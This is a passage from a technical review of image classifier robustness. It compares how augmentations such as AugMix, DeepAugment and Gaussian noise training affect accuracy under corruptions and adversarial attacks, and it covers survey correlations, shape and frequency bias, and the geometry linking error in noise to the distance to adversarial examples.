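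They suggest that the two kinds of training may teach networks to use different features. On this view, based on work by Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary networks rely partly on patterns that predict the class well but that an attacker can alter with a tiny change. Adversarial training discourages the use of these patterns, but training on fog or rotation need not, since the patterns may still predict the class in the altered pictures. The idea fits the attack results, though the experiment does not test it directly.

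### The exceptions and their budgets

The table lists every case in these comparisons where a single augmentation raised adversarial accuracy by at least one percentage point. For DeepAugment on CIFAR-10, it shows the version with ten copies, which did best. It leaves out combinations of methods and ANT, whose gains are close to those of Gaussian noise. "AutoAttack+" stands for AutoAttack with MultiTargeted.

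Only one of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rows uses a perturbation budget that RobustBench uses for the same dataset. That row shows a gain of 1.6 points for DeepAugment on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 0.5. The largest gain, 40.5 points, was measured at an eighth of the usual ℓ∞ budget. The table has no row for Stylized-ImageNet.

| Augmentation | Dataset | Attack | Budget | Ordinary network | Augmented network | Gain in points |
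|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack+ | ℓ∞ 1/255 | 24.2% | 64.7% | 40.5 |
| DeepAugment | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack+ | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 0.9% | 21.4% | 20.5 |
| DeepAugment | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack+ | ℓ2 0.5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 1.6 |
| AugMix | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack+ | ℓ∞ 1/255 | 24.2% | 28.5% | 4.3 |
| AugMix | CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 8.7% | 13.2% | 4.5 |
| PixMix | CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 8.7% | 17.9% | 9.2 |
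| AugMix | CIFAR-100 | PGD, 20 steps | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 3.2% | 4.4% | 1.2 |
| PixMix | CIFAR-100 | PGD, 20 steps | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 3.2% | 7.1% | 3.9 |
| DeepAugment | ImageNet | PGD, 100 steps | ℓ2 0.5 | 14.8% | 17.8% | 2.9 |
| Gaussian noise | ImageNet | PGD, 200 steps | ℓ∞ 0.001 | 18.1% | 28.1% | 10.0 |
| Gaussian noise | ImageNet | DDN, 200 steps | ℓ2 0.125 | 41.1% | 49.0% | 7.9 |
| Gaussian noise | MNIST | PGD, 100 steps | ℓ∞ 0.1 | 55.8% | 73.6% | 17.8 |
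| Gaussian noise | MNIST | DDN, 100 steps | ℓ2 1.5 | 73.2% | 89.2% | 16.0 |

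## Surveys of many trained models

A survey runs the same tests on many networks, most of them published by other teams. It can show whether networks that do well on corruptions and renditions also tend to do well under attack. It is weaker evidence about the effect of any single augmentation, because published networks usually differ in other ways, such as training time.

### Forty-eight versions of one network

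Gavrikov and Keuper's *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) is the survey most relevant to these augmentations. It covers 48 ResNet-50 networks with the same architecture, none of them trained on photographs from outside ImageNet. Twelve used augmentations, three used Stylized-ImageNet, and 15 came from one study of adversarial training, including one with a perturbation budget of zero. The rest were a baseline, six networks first trained without labels, ten trained with newer recipes designed mainly for clean accuracy, and one whose filters kept their random starting values.

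The two researchers ran every test themselves on one system because they had found published scores often came from incompatible procedures. For example, some teams resize and crop the ImageNet-C images a second time, which removes detail.

The attack was PGD with 40 steps of 2/255 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255, an eighth of the usual ImageNet budget. The budget is small because networks without adversarial training are so easy to fool. The table shows the main augmentation networks beside the baseline and the adversarially trained network that scored highest. Corruption accuracy is averaged over all 19 ImageNet-C corruptions, including the four meant for tuning.

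| Training, ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Rendition accuracy | Adversarial accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.15% | 41.12% | 36.16% | 18.39% |
| SIN alone | 60.18% | 39.76% | 40.17% | 12.33% |
| SIN and ordinary photographs | 74.59% | 46.91% | 41.55% | 22.47% |
| PixMix | 78.09% | 52.99% | 40.31% | 23.02% |
| PRIME | 76.91% | 55.27% | 42.20% | 30.82% |
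| AugMix | 77.53% | 50.77% | 41.03% | 30.96% |
| DeepAugment | 76.65% | 54.40% | 42.25% | 32.51% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.80% | 59.53% | 46.79% | 40.40% |
| Noisy images | 67.22% | 44.40% | 36.64% | 48.27% |
| NoisyMix | 77.05% | 54.23% | 45.77% | 50.70% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 72.04% | 38.82% | 40.96% | 66.39% |

PRIME applies random distortions of colour, position and frequency content. NoisyMix combines augmentation with injected noise and a penalty on unstable predictions.

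Every augmentation in the table except SIN used alone raises adversarial accuracy at this budget. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix more than doubles it. PixMix, which had zero accuracy on ImageNet at 2/255, reaches 23%. NoisyMix has the highest adversarial accuracy of the networks without adversarial training, and its clean accuracy is also higher than the baseline's.

For comparison, adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.01 produced a score of 30.56%, about the same as AugMix. A budget of 0.03 produced 40.05%, about the same as DeepAugment and AugMix together. Both budgets are very small compared with that of the test attack, which can change an image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.76, roughly 25 times the larger training budget.

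The attack may have been weaker than its 40 steps suggest. Each step was four times as long as the budget, so the projection left nearly every pixel value at one end of its allowed range or the other, and the attack could not settle on values in between. Rusak and colleagues used 200 steps and about half this budget, and reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to 18.1%. The two studies tested their baselines differently, but the comparison suggests that a better-tuned attack would lower the scores in the table.

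Some of the gains may also come from other training choices. A newer recipe from the software library TorchVision with no special defence against attacks scored 39.90%, almost as much as DeepAugment combined with AugMix. The AugMix network was trained for 180 passes through the data. When Calian and colleagues trained ImageNet networks themselves, AugMix slightly lowered accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of length 0.5, a smaller change than the attack used for the scores above allows. The 12.6-point gain for AugMix was measured on one published network and may not hold for the method in general.

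### Rank correlations depend on which networks are included

Gavrikov and Keuper compared the tests using Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each score with its position in the ranking, so that only the order counts. For n networks without ties,

$$r = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where dᵢ is the difference between network i's positions in the two rankings. The result runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. To check that a correlation was not due to chance, they shuffled the data repeatedly and counted how often a random order gave an equally large value. They treated a correlation as zero if this happened at least 5% of the time.

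Scores on most of the ImageNet tests were positively correlated. Clean accuracy had an average correlation of 0.79 with the other tests, excluding PGD and the test on stylized images. PGD accuracy was unrelated to accuracy on most of the other tests. The eleven highest PGD scores all belonged to adversarially trained networks, which were mediocre or poor on corruptions.

Among the baseline and the 12 augmentation networks alone, better corruption accuracy still usually goes with better adversarial accuracy. The main exception is the network trained on noisy images, which ranks fourth from the bottom on corruptions but second from the top under attack. Applying the formula to the published scores for these 13 networks gives a sum of squared differences of 140 and a correlation of 0.62.

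Adding just the five networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks to the original 13 changes the correlation from 0.62 to −0.36. All five do worse than the baseline on corruptions but better than every augmentation network under attack.

A survey's correlations therefore depend on which networks it includes. Gavrikov and Keuper note that trends among their adversarially trained networks may not hold for adversarial training in general, because these networks shared all training settings except the attack and so are much more alike than the others.

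### Shape bias

Reliance on texture is one popular explanation for both kinds of failure. Gavrikov and Keuper measured this reliance with images whose shape and texture conflict, which Geirhos and Michaelis had also used. The measure, shape bias, is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People have an average shape bias of 0.96.

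They also measured how networks depend on coarse and fine detail. Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns. The low frequencies, which are broad waves, carry the layout, and the high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. They removed one end of this range at four cutoffs, measured accuracy on the filtered pictures, and divided that accuracy by clean accuracy.

| Training, ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Adversarial accuracy |
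|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 18.39% |
| SIN alone | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 12.33% |
| AugMix | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 30.96% |
| DeepAugment | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 32.51% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 40.40% |
| NoisyMix | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 50.70% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 66.39% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 52.57% |

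Training on SIN alone, where repainted textures no longer indicate the class, raised shape bias from 0.21 to 0.81, but that network had the lowest adversarial accuracy of all 48. A network can evidently learn to classify by shape and still be easy to fool with tiny changes. Low clean accuracy explains part of the result, but of the clean images the network classified correctly, it still classified only 20% correctly under attack, compared with 24% for the baseline. The network trained against ℓ∞ 8/255 attacks had a similar shape bias, 0.72, and its adversarial accuracy was 40 points higher.

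Shape bias does not explain the other results well either. Among the adversarially trained networks, adversarial accuracy was highest at a shape bias of about 0.5 and lower above and below that value. Among the other networks, shape bias was moderately related only to accuracy on images that lack ordinary textures, such as renditions and sketches. Across all 48 networks, those with more shape bias tended to have lower clean accuracy.

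### Reliance on fine detail

Attacks on ImageNet networks mostly alter high frequencies. According to the frequency explanation, a network that uses only the coarse content of a picture should therefore be harder to attack. The adversarially trained networks fit this idea, since they recognized almost nothing from high frequencies alone. Across the whole collection, networks with better accuracy on coarse pictures also tended to have better adversarial accuracy.

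The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix did better on coarse pictures than any adversarially trained network, but 11 of the adversarially trained networks beat it under attack by at least 12 points. The ordinary network and NoisyMix both score only 0.01 for using high frequencies, yet their adversarial accuracies are 18% and 51%, respectively. A network that recognizes little from fine detail alone may still use that detail in a complete picture, where a small change to it could change the decision.

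Networks that could use some high-frequency detail generally did better on clean images, corruptions and renditions, but worse under adversarial attack. Gavrikov and Keuper found the same kind of conflict with a third measure, the critical band, which is the range of frequencies where added noise disrupts recognition. A narrower band was associated with better accuracy on clean and corrupted images but worse adversarial accuracy. They conclude that no single bias they tested can explain every kind of robustness, although some may be necessary for it.

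Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, found a similar frequency pattern with a different measure. For each correctly classified picture, they measured how much of the frequency range, starting from the lowest frequencies, a network needed to give the right answer. The average for ResNet-50 was 32.1 after ordinary training and 22.8 after adversarial training, and adversarial training also lowered the average for every other architecture they compared.

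Adversarial training raised the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R from 35.4% to 40.3%, but worsened its mCE from 76.7 to 84.7. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, adversarial training had lowered accuracy on renditions, but that network had lost far more clean accuracy. Adversarial training can therefore help with cartoons and paintings if the loss of clean accuracy is moderate. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to greater use of shape, and note that it did not extend to unfamiliar viewpoints or, for most architectures, to corruptions.

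### Larger surveys

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, come closest to a large-scale controlled experiment. They tested 49 standard architectures and more than 1,000 automatically generated ones. They also switched 11 training techniques on and off while keeping the other settings fixed. They tested AugMix this way on six architectures, including ResNet-50, a vision transformer (which processes a picture as a set of patches) and an MLP-Mixer (a simpler patch-based design).

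The survey used nine attacks, each with a small, a medium and a large budget. The ℓ∞ budgets were 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255. Its summary score is the share of correctly classified images that remain correctly classified under every attack at a given budget level.

On this score, augmentation with AugMix or Mixup made networks less robust in most cases. AugMix still raised the ImageNet-C score from 41.4 to 44.3 for ResNet-50 and from 26.6 to 40.3 for the MLP-Mixer. The drop in robustness to attack is the opposite of the pattern for AugMix among the 48 ResNet-50s. Tang and colleagues matched the training of the two networks and used many more attacks, so their result is better evidence about AugMix itself. However, their AugMix ResNet-50 was trained for 100 passes through the data instead of the published network's 180 and gained much less on corruptions, so it may not have received the method's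 full benefit.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 ImageNet networks of many designs. They measured adversarial robustness with FGSM and PGD. They divided accuracy after each kind of alteration by clean accuracy, so that generally better networks would not automatically lead every ranking. Adversarial robustness had a rank correlation of 0.01 with corruption robustness and −0.08 with robustness to renditions, sketches and similar pictures, neither clearly different from zero. A check with AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions.

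Dividing by clean accuracy also changes how adversarial training compares with the baseline in the smaller survey. The ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ 4/255 attacks had a corruption accuracy of 33.7%, seven points below the baseline. As a share of clean accuracy, the two are almost equal, at 0.53 and 0.54, while DeepAugment and AugMix together reach 0.79. On this measure, adversarial training barely changes corruption robustness on ImageNet, and the augmentations improve it.

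Hesse and colleagues found that training transformers on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset than ImageNet-1k, made them more robust to corruptions but less robust to attacks.

### AutoAttack scores at the usual budget

Two of the largest collections of AutoAttack results on ImageNet contain no scores for networks trained with AugMix, DeepAugment or Stylized-ImageNet. Liu and colleagues tested 55 networks, none trained with these methods. Mao and colleagues include such networks in their EasyRobust toolkit, but they classify the training methods as ones for handling unfamiliar images and report AutoAttack scores only for adversarially trained networks.

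Under ℓ∞ attacks of size 4/255, Liu and colleagues measured 34.1% accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and Mao and colleagues measured 34.9% for theirs. The best network in each survey was a Swin Transformer, which combines image patches at several scales. The best accuracy was 62.3% in Liu's survey and 47.4% in Mao's, which left out the largest models.

The missing scores would almost certainly be very low, because PGD at half this budget left such networks with almost no accuracy in the controlled comparisons.

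Liu and colleagues found that augmentation helped in adversarial training. A small Swin Transformer scored 48.7% under AutoAttack after plain adversarial training, 49.7% with random edits added, and 54.9% with both random edits and Mixup. They explain that adversarial training tends to overfit and that more varied images reduce this. In *PIXMIX*, Mixup lowered adversarial accuracy under ordinary training, so the same augmentation can help or hurt depending on whether the training is adversarial.

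### No single budget ranks every network

A survey at the usual attack budget cannot distinguish between networks trained without adversarial training. Tang and colleagues' ordinary vision transformer withstood all the attacks on 22.3% of its correctly classified images at the small budgets, 0.06% at the medium ones and none at the large ones. If dozens of networks score between 0.00% and 0.06%, their order is mostly chance, but a rank correlation would still count each tiny difference as a full rank.

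Attacks with a small budget can be too weak to compare the robustness of adversarially trained networks. In Gavrikov and Keuper's test, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained against 8/255 attacks fell only from 54.5% on clean images to 52.6% under attack. It ranks last among the five networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks because its clean accuracy is the lowest, even though it was trained against much larger changes than the others.

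Rankings can also reverse between perturbation budgets. Liu and colleagues compared two adversarially trained 152-layer ResNets, and the one trained against larger perturbations scored lower at 4/255 (41.0% versus 46.7%) but higher at 8/255. Tang and colleagues found a similar reversal between 0.5/255 and 2/255 when comparing a transformer and a ResNeXt without adversarial training.

Liu and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget ε. To save computation, they searched for the smallest budget at which an attack succeeded on each image, then counted the images still classified correctly at each ε. Plotting this curve for AugMix, DeepAugment and SIN networks between zero and 2/255 would show their differences much better than any single score.

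### RobustBench's separate leaderboards

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench with separate tables for ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks and common corruptions. The corruption table lists accuracy on clean and corrupted images but not under attack, so a network can rank first there without being tested against attacks.

In August 2025, the CIFAR-10 corruption table on RobustBench had 23 entries, the newest from 2022. NoisyMix and an ensemble of networks with 95% of their connections removed tied for first at 92.78% accuracy. The best entry that used AugMix without other additions ranked seventh, at 89.09%. None of the top 11 entries was trained for ℓ∞ or ℓ2 robustness, although three added another kind of worst-case search to training.

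The highest-ranked entry trained for robustness to standard attacks was 12th, with 88.23%. It is a very large network adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The same method with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 came 18th, with 82.82%. In two other pairs of entries, ℓ2 training also scored higher, by about six and nine points.

The leading entries do not overlap, but adversarially trained networks still do fairly well on the CIFAR-10 corruption table. All of them beat the ordinary network, which is last with 73.46%. On ImageNet, most adversarially trained networks do worse on corruptions than ordinary ones, so the relation between adversarial training and corruption robustness can differ between datasets. The CIFAR-10 comparison is not controlled, however, since many entries are much larger than the ordinary network and some used extra data.

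The ℓ∞ table has continued to change, but the corruption table has not. The model leading the ℓ∞ table in April 2026 is not among the 23 entries in the corruption table.

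## Geometry and measurement: why accuracy in Gaussian noise brings little adversarial accuracy

Ford and colleagues give a geometric reason why accuracy in Gaussian noise and adversarial accuracy go together, which surveys of networks can't provide. If a classifier mislabels even a small share of the noisy copies of an image, it probably also mislabels some picture very close to the original. By this argument, training on noise should give a network some protection against attacks, but the calculated gain is so small that most tests at ordinary perturbation budgets would miss it.

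### A linear classifier in noise

If a classifier computes a score w·x + b from an image x and answers correctly when the score is positive, its errors fill a half-space, the region on the far side of the flat boundary where the score is zero. The ℓ2 distance from a clean image x₀ to the nearest error is d = (w·x₀ + b)/‖w‖₂.

Now add Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary, or straight away from it, changes the score. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so this part is a single normal random number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The classifier makes an error when this number carries the image more than d towards the boundary. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below t, the error rate μ and the distance are

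$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. The formula doesn't include the number of pixel values, n, but the length of the noise is typically σ√n. With only three values, the noise would have a length of about 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the noise has a length of about 5.54, more than 20 times that distance. Nearly all of this length lies in directions that don't affect the score, while an attacker can use the whole budget in the one direction that does.

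Ford and colleagues show something similar in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. For one test image, the network mislabelled about 1.7% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.05. From that rate, the formula puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.11, and PGD found one at 0.12. They also averaged many of the misclassified noisy copies. Each copy was about 2.8 from the clean image, but their average was only 0.33 away, and the network still mislabelled it. Averaging cancelled most of the irrelevant noise and kept the copies' shared shift towards the boundary.

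### How far the boundary moves when the error rate falls

The distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls. The table applies the formula to a CIFAR-10 image in noise with σ = 0.1. The last column converts the distance to the ℓ∞ norm, assuming that all the weights in w have the same size, so that the attacker changes every value by the same amount and the ℓ∞ distance is d/√n. With unequal weights the ℓ∞ distance would be larger.

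| Error rate in noise | ℓ2 distance to the nearest error | ℓ∞ distance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.6/255 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 1.1/255 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 1.4/255 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 | 1.7/255 |
| 0.00003% | 0.50 | 2.3/255 |
| about 10⁻⁶⁷ | 1.74 | 8/255 |

If an augmentation cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.01%, the classifier makes a hundredth as many mistakes in noise, but the nearest error is only 1.6 times as far away. Attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 or the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 succeed both before and after the improvement. Only a test at an ℓ∞ budget of about 1.5/255 would reveal the difference. To withstand the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the classifier would need an error rate in this noise far too small to measure.

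Accuracy in Gaussian noise doesn't bring adversarial accuracy any more easily on larger images. For ImageNet, Ford and colleagues calculate that a linear classifier would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ in very heavy noise (σ = 0.6) for the nearest error to be more than 5.0 away from the clean image in ℓ2 distance. The usual ImageNet budget of ℓ∞ 4/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 6.1.

Error rates after noise training are far higher than these. In the same paper, a CIFAR-10 network trained on noise with σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of new images with the same noise. A network trained on noise with σ = 0.075 classified 90.4% of new images correctly at that noise level.

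The formula applies to one image at a time, so an average error rate doesn't show how close a typical image is to an error. A network with 99% accuracy in noise might mislabel 1% of the noisy copies of every image, or all the noisy copies of one image in a hundred and none of the others. In the second case, most images could be quite far from any error. Ford and colleagues tested two noise-trained networks and found errors around many of the test images, so the average is not explained by a few images whose noisy copies are nearly all mislabeled.

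### What the isoperimetric inequality bounds

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for an error set of any shape. It concerns the distance from noisy images to the nearest error, not the distance from the clean image.

The best-known isoperimetric result is about fences. Of all the plots of land with a given area, a circular one needs the least fence. The Gaussian version asks which set of points grows least when one adds everything within a distance ε of it, given that a random noisy image lands in the set with probability μ. The answer is a half-space. For noisy copies x of an image and any error set E with error rate μ,

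$$\mathbb{P}\big[\,d(x,E)\le\varepsilon\,\big]\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

The right-hand side reaches one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). If the error rate is below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99.6% lie within 0.5. Training can loosen these limits only by lowering the error rate in noise.

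An artificial example shows why the theorem doesn't cover clean images. Suppose a classifier is correct everywhere within a distance of 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond it. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies lie beyond this distance and are misclassified. A typical noisy copy is only about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error and would withstand every attack at the usual budgets.

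Ford and colleagues correctly say that a classifier's errors in noise logically imply adversarial examples for noisy images. For clean images, the link depends on the decision boundaries of real classifiers being roughly flat near the image, so it has to be established by measurement.

### Measurements on trained networks

To test the flat-boundary formula, the team estimated, for each test image, the noise level at which a network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies and the distance to the nearest error PGD could find, up to a limit of 1. They tested ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Most images fell close to the line the formula predicts.

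On average, noise training and adversarial training each increased both the amount of noise a network could tolerate and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance. The adversarially trained network also deviated most from the formula, with errors further away than the formula would predict from its accuracy in noise. The noise-trained networks in this test were trained on noise with standard deviations of up to 0.4.

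The researchers then tested noisy images, as in the theorem, by running 200 steps of PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. All five networks were already close to the theoretical limit, which left little room to improve the shape of the decision boundary. For these images, most of the benefit of adversarial training therefore came from a lower error rate in noise.

Under a direct 100-step PGD attack, noise training improved adversarial accuracy moderately, and adversarial training improved it more. The two methods gave almost the same corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, so that measure alone would not have shown which network was harder to attack. Corruption accuracy was 81.2% after training with noise of up to σ = 0.1, 80.9% after adversarial training, and 76.3% for the ordinary network.

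The formula roughly estimates the perturbation size at which the gain from noise training should disappear. For a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least 0.1%. Each of those images should have an error within an ℓ2 distance of 0.31, or about 1.4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm if the weights are equal. On this estimate, the network misclassifies at least 40% of the images before the attack budget reaches 2/255, and no accuracy should remain at 8/255. The ten-point gain that Rusak and colleagues measured on ImageNet at a budget of 0.25/255 is consistent with this estimate.

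The formula can also badly overestimate the distance to the nearest error, because the rate of a rare error in noise indicates roughly how far away that region of errors is, but not how close other regions are. For a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. From that rate, the formula puts the nearest "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an attack free to choose any wrong class reached "indri" at 0.024.

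Handwritten digits are a clearer exception. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resists small ℓ∞ changes, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was only 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When random pixels were turned black or white, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. A digit network that resists attacks by rounding pixels to black or white has a boundary that is far from flat, so the connection between adversarial accuracy and accuracy in noise no longer holds.

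Even so, noise is a useful check on claimed defences. Ford and colleagues tested several that had appeared to work only because they hid the gradient, including JPEG compression, random resizing and reducing the number of brightness levels. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. In the published version of the paper, they propose error in noise as an easily computed measure for new defences. It is better at exposing defences that fail than at confirming ones that work, because a network can become much more accurate in noise with almost no gain under attack, as happened with adversarial noise training on ImageNet.

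### Noise as a proposed defence

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, had already proposed Gaussian noise as a defence in its own right. They argued that adversarial training strengthens a network in only a few directions around each image, usually one, and leaves it open to attack in the rest. Noise explores many directions and costs almost nothing to produce. Their training objective replaces the worst change in adversarial training with an average:

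$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]$$

They made ten noisy copies of each training image, with σ = 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10, and sometimes also capped the values that pass between the network's layers.

Random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose, a weakness that Goodfellow and colleagues had already found with digits. Ten random samples per image, or even ten thousand, cover very little of a 3,072-dimensional space.

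Their CIFAR-10 results also don't fully support their conclusions. The table shows accuracy under attacks that they computed on a separate, undefended network and then transferred to the models being tested. Random + FGSM adds a little noise before taking the gradient step. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for small changes that cause an error.

| Attack, copied from another network | Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | Noise-trained, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary, MNIST | Noise-trained, MNIST |
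|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Random + FGSM | 57.2% | 71.9% | 40.7% | 80.3% |
| DeepFool | 77.8% | 76.8% | 93.0% | 97.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 77.8% | 76.6% | 93.1% | 97.9% |

Noise training helped against every one of these attacks on digits. On CIFAR-10 it helped only against the two versions of FGSM and slightly lowered accuracy under the others. Copied attacks are weak, since a change just large enough to fool one network often fails on another. Zantedeschi and colleagues also attacked the defended networks directly, but mainly with FGSM and never with PGD. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of robustness to a determined attacker.

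Gaussian augmentation nevertheless became standard in defence software. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a widely available code library, lists it among the library's defences and describes its independence from the attack strategy as an important advantage. That independence is also why it gives so little protection. By 2026 the method serves more as a point of comparison, as in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), for example, which compares it with noise injected inside the network.

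### Overfitting to one noise level

Under the half-space formula, errors become much rarer as noise gets weaker. If the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, a flat boundary implies a rate of about two in a million at σ = 0.05. Networks trained only on noisy images can behave quite differently.

Kireev and colleagues explain this with the same geometry. Because noise with a fixed σ has nearly the same length every time, nearly all noisy copies of an image lie near the surface of a sphere centred on the clean image. At σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, the sphere has a radius of about 2.77. Training lowers the average loss near this surface but does not directly constrain the loss deep inside the sphere, where an attacker with a budget of 0.5 searches.

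For a network trained only on images with noise of σ = 0.05, the average loss on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images was lowest at a noise level just under 0.05. It rose on both sides across the tested range of zero to σ = 0.1, so the loss was higher on clean images than on images with noise near the training level. Mixing clean images into each training batch largely removed this problem on CIFAR-10.

The effect was stronger on ImageNet-100. When every training image was noisy, the best noise level the team found was the smallest they tried, σ = 0.001, and even that slightly lowered corruption accuracy. Keeping half the training images clean did not fully solve the problem. The loss still had a local peak at σ = 0.2, where it was about 1.6 times as high as at σ = 0.45, although the noise was less than half as strong.

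Larger networks may be more prone to this. In a comparison using σ = 0.055, *Training Image Derivatives* (2023) found that as networks grew, their error on noisy training images fell slowly, while their error on clean test images and at other noise levels rose.

Ford and colleagues varied the noise level from image to image, so their measurements are a relatively favourable case for noise training. A network trained at a single noise level could overfit to it and do very well on a test at that level, and the formula would then overestimate the distance to its nearest error. Kireev and colleagues saw no such overfitting with adversarial training, which searches the whole ball around an image, not just its surface.

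### Frequencies

Noise and attacks can also be compared by frequency. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added waves of a single frequency to test images, keeping the ℓ2 norm fixed, and recorded the error for each frequency. On CIFAR-10, where the norm was 4, the ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training both made networks far more tolerant of high frequencies and slightly less tolerant of the lowest ones.

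This fits the uneven results on corruptions. Gaussian noise has a lot of fine detail compared with photographs. Many kinds of blur also mainly change fine detail, whereas fog and loss of contrast mostly change the broad layout of light and dark. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over severities.

| Training | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
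| Ordinary | 67.7% | 56.8% | 90.0% | 82.3% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.3% | 80.5% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 82.9% |
| Adversarial training | 82.8% | 80.2% | 72.6% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Ordinary, with a filter that removes fine detail | 74.5% | 87.7% | 81.9% | 69.2% | 83.0% |

In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) found that noise training lowered their CIFAR-10 network's corruption error, measured relative to the ordinary network, by 11%. The reduction was only 0.5% when they left the noise corruptions out of the test.

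Corruption accuracy should not be read as resistance to attack. In the last row of the table, a simple filter in front of the network raises the average as much as noise training does. But Yin and colleagues argue that removing fine detail should not be expected to stop an attacker, who can search for errors among the broader patterns instead. The ordinary network was not robust at any frequency, except possibly the very lowest. They say this is why JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, fails as a defence.

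They also ran PGD and examined the changes it made. For the ordinary network, the changes were spread about evenly over all frequencies, much like Gaussian noise. For the adversarially trained network, they were concentrated in the low frequencies. An attack on an ordinary network can thus have nearly the same mix of frequencies as random noise, yet do far more damage at a tiny fraction of the noise's length, because PGD lines the waves up with the gradient. A network can therefore learn to tolerate random noise with that mix of frequencies and still be vulnerable to PGD.

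Training on noise with matching frequencies failed even for fog, an ordinary corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy on real fog images fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the worst.

These patterns come from a few convolutional networks. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) used the frequencies in a network's input gradient to measure its sensitivity, and found that this sensitivity depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. The conclusion about fine detail may therefore not hold for every modern architecture.

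### A guarantee for a vote over noisy copies

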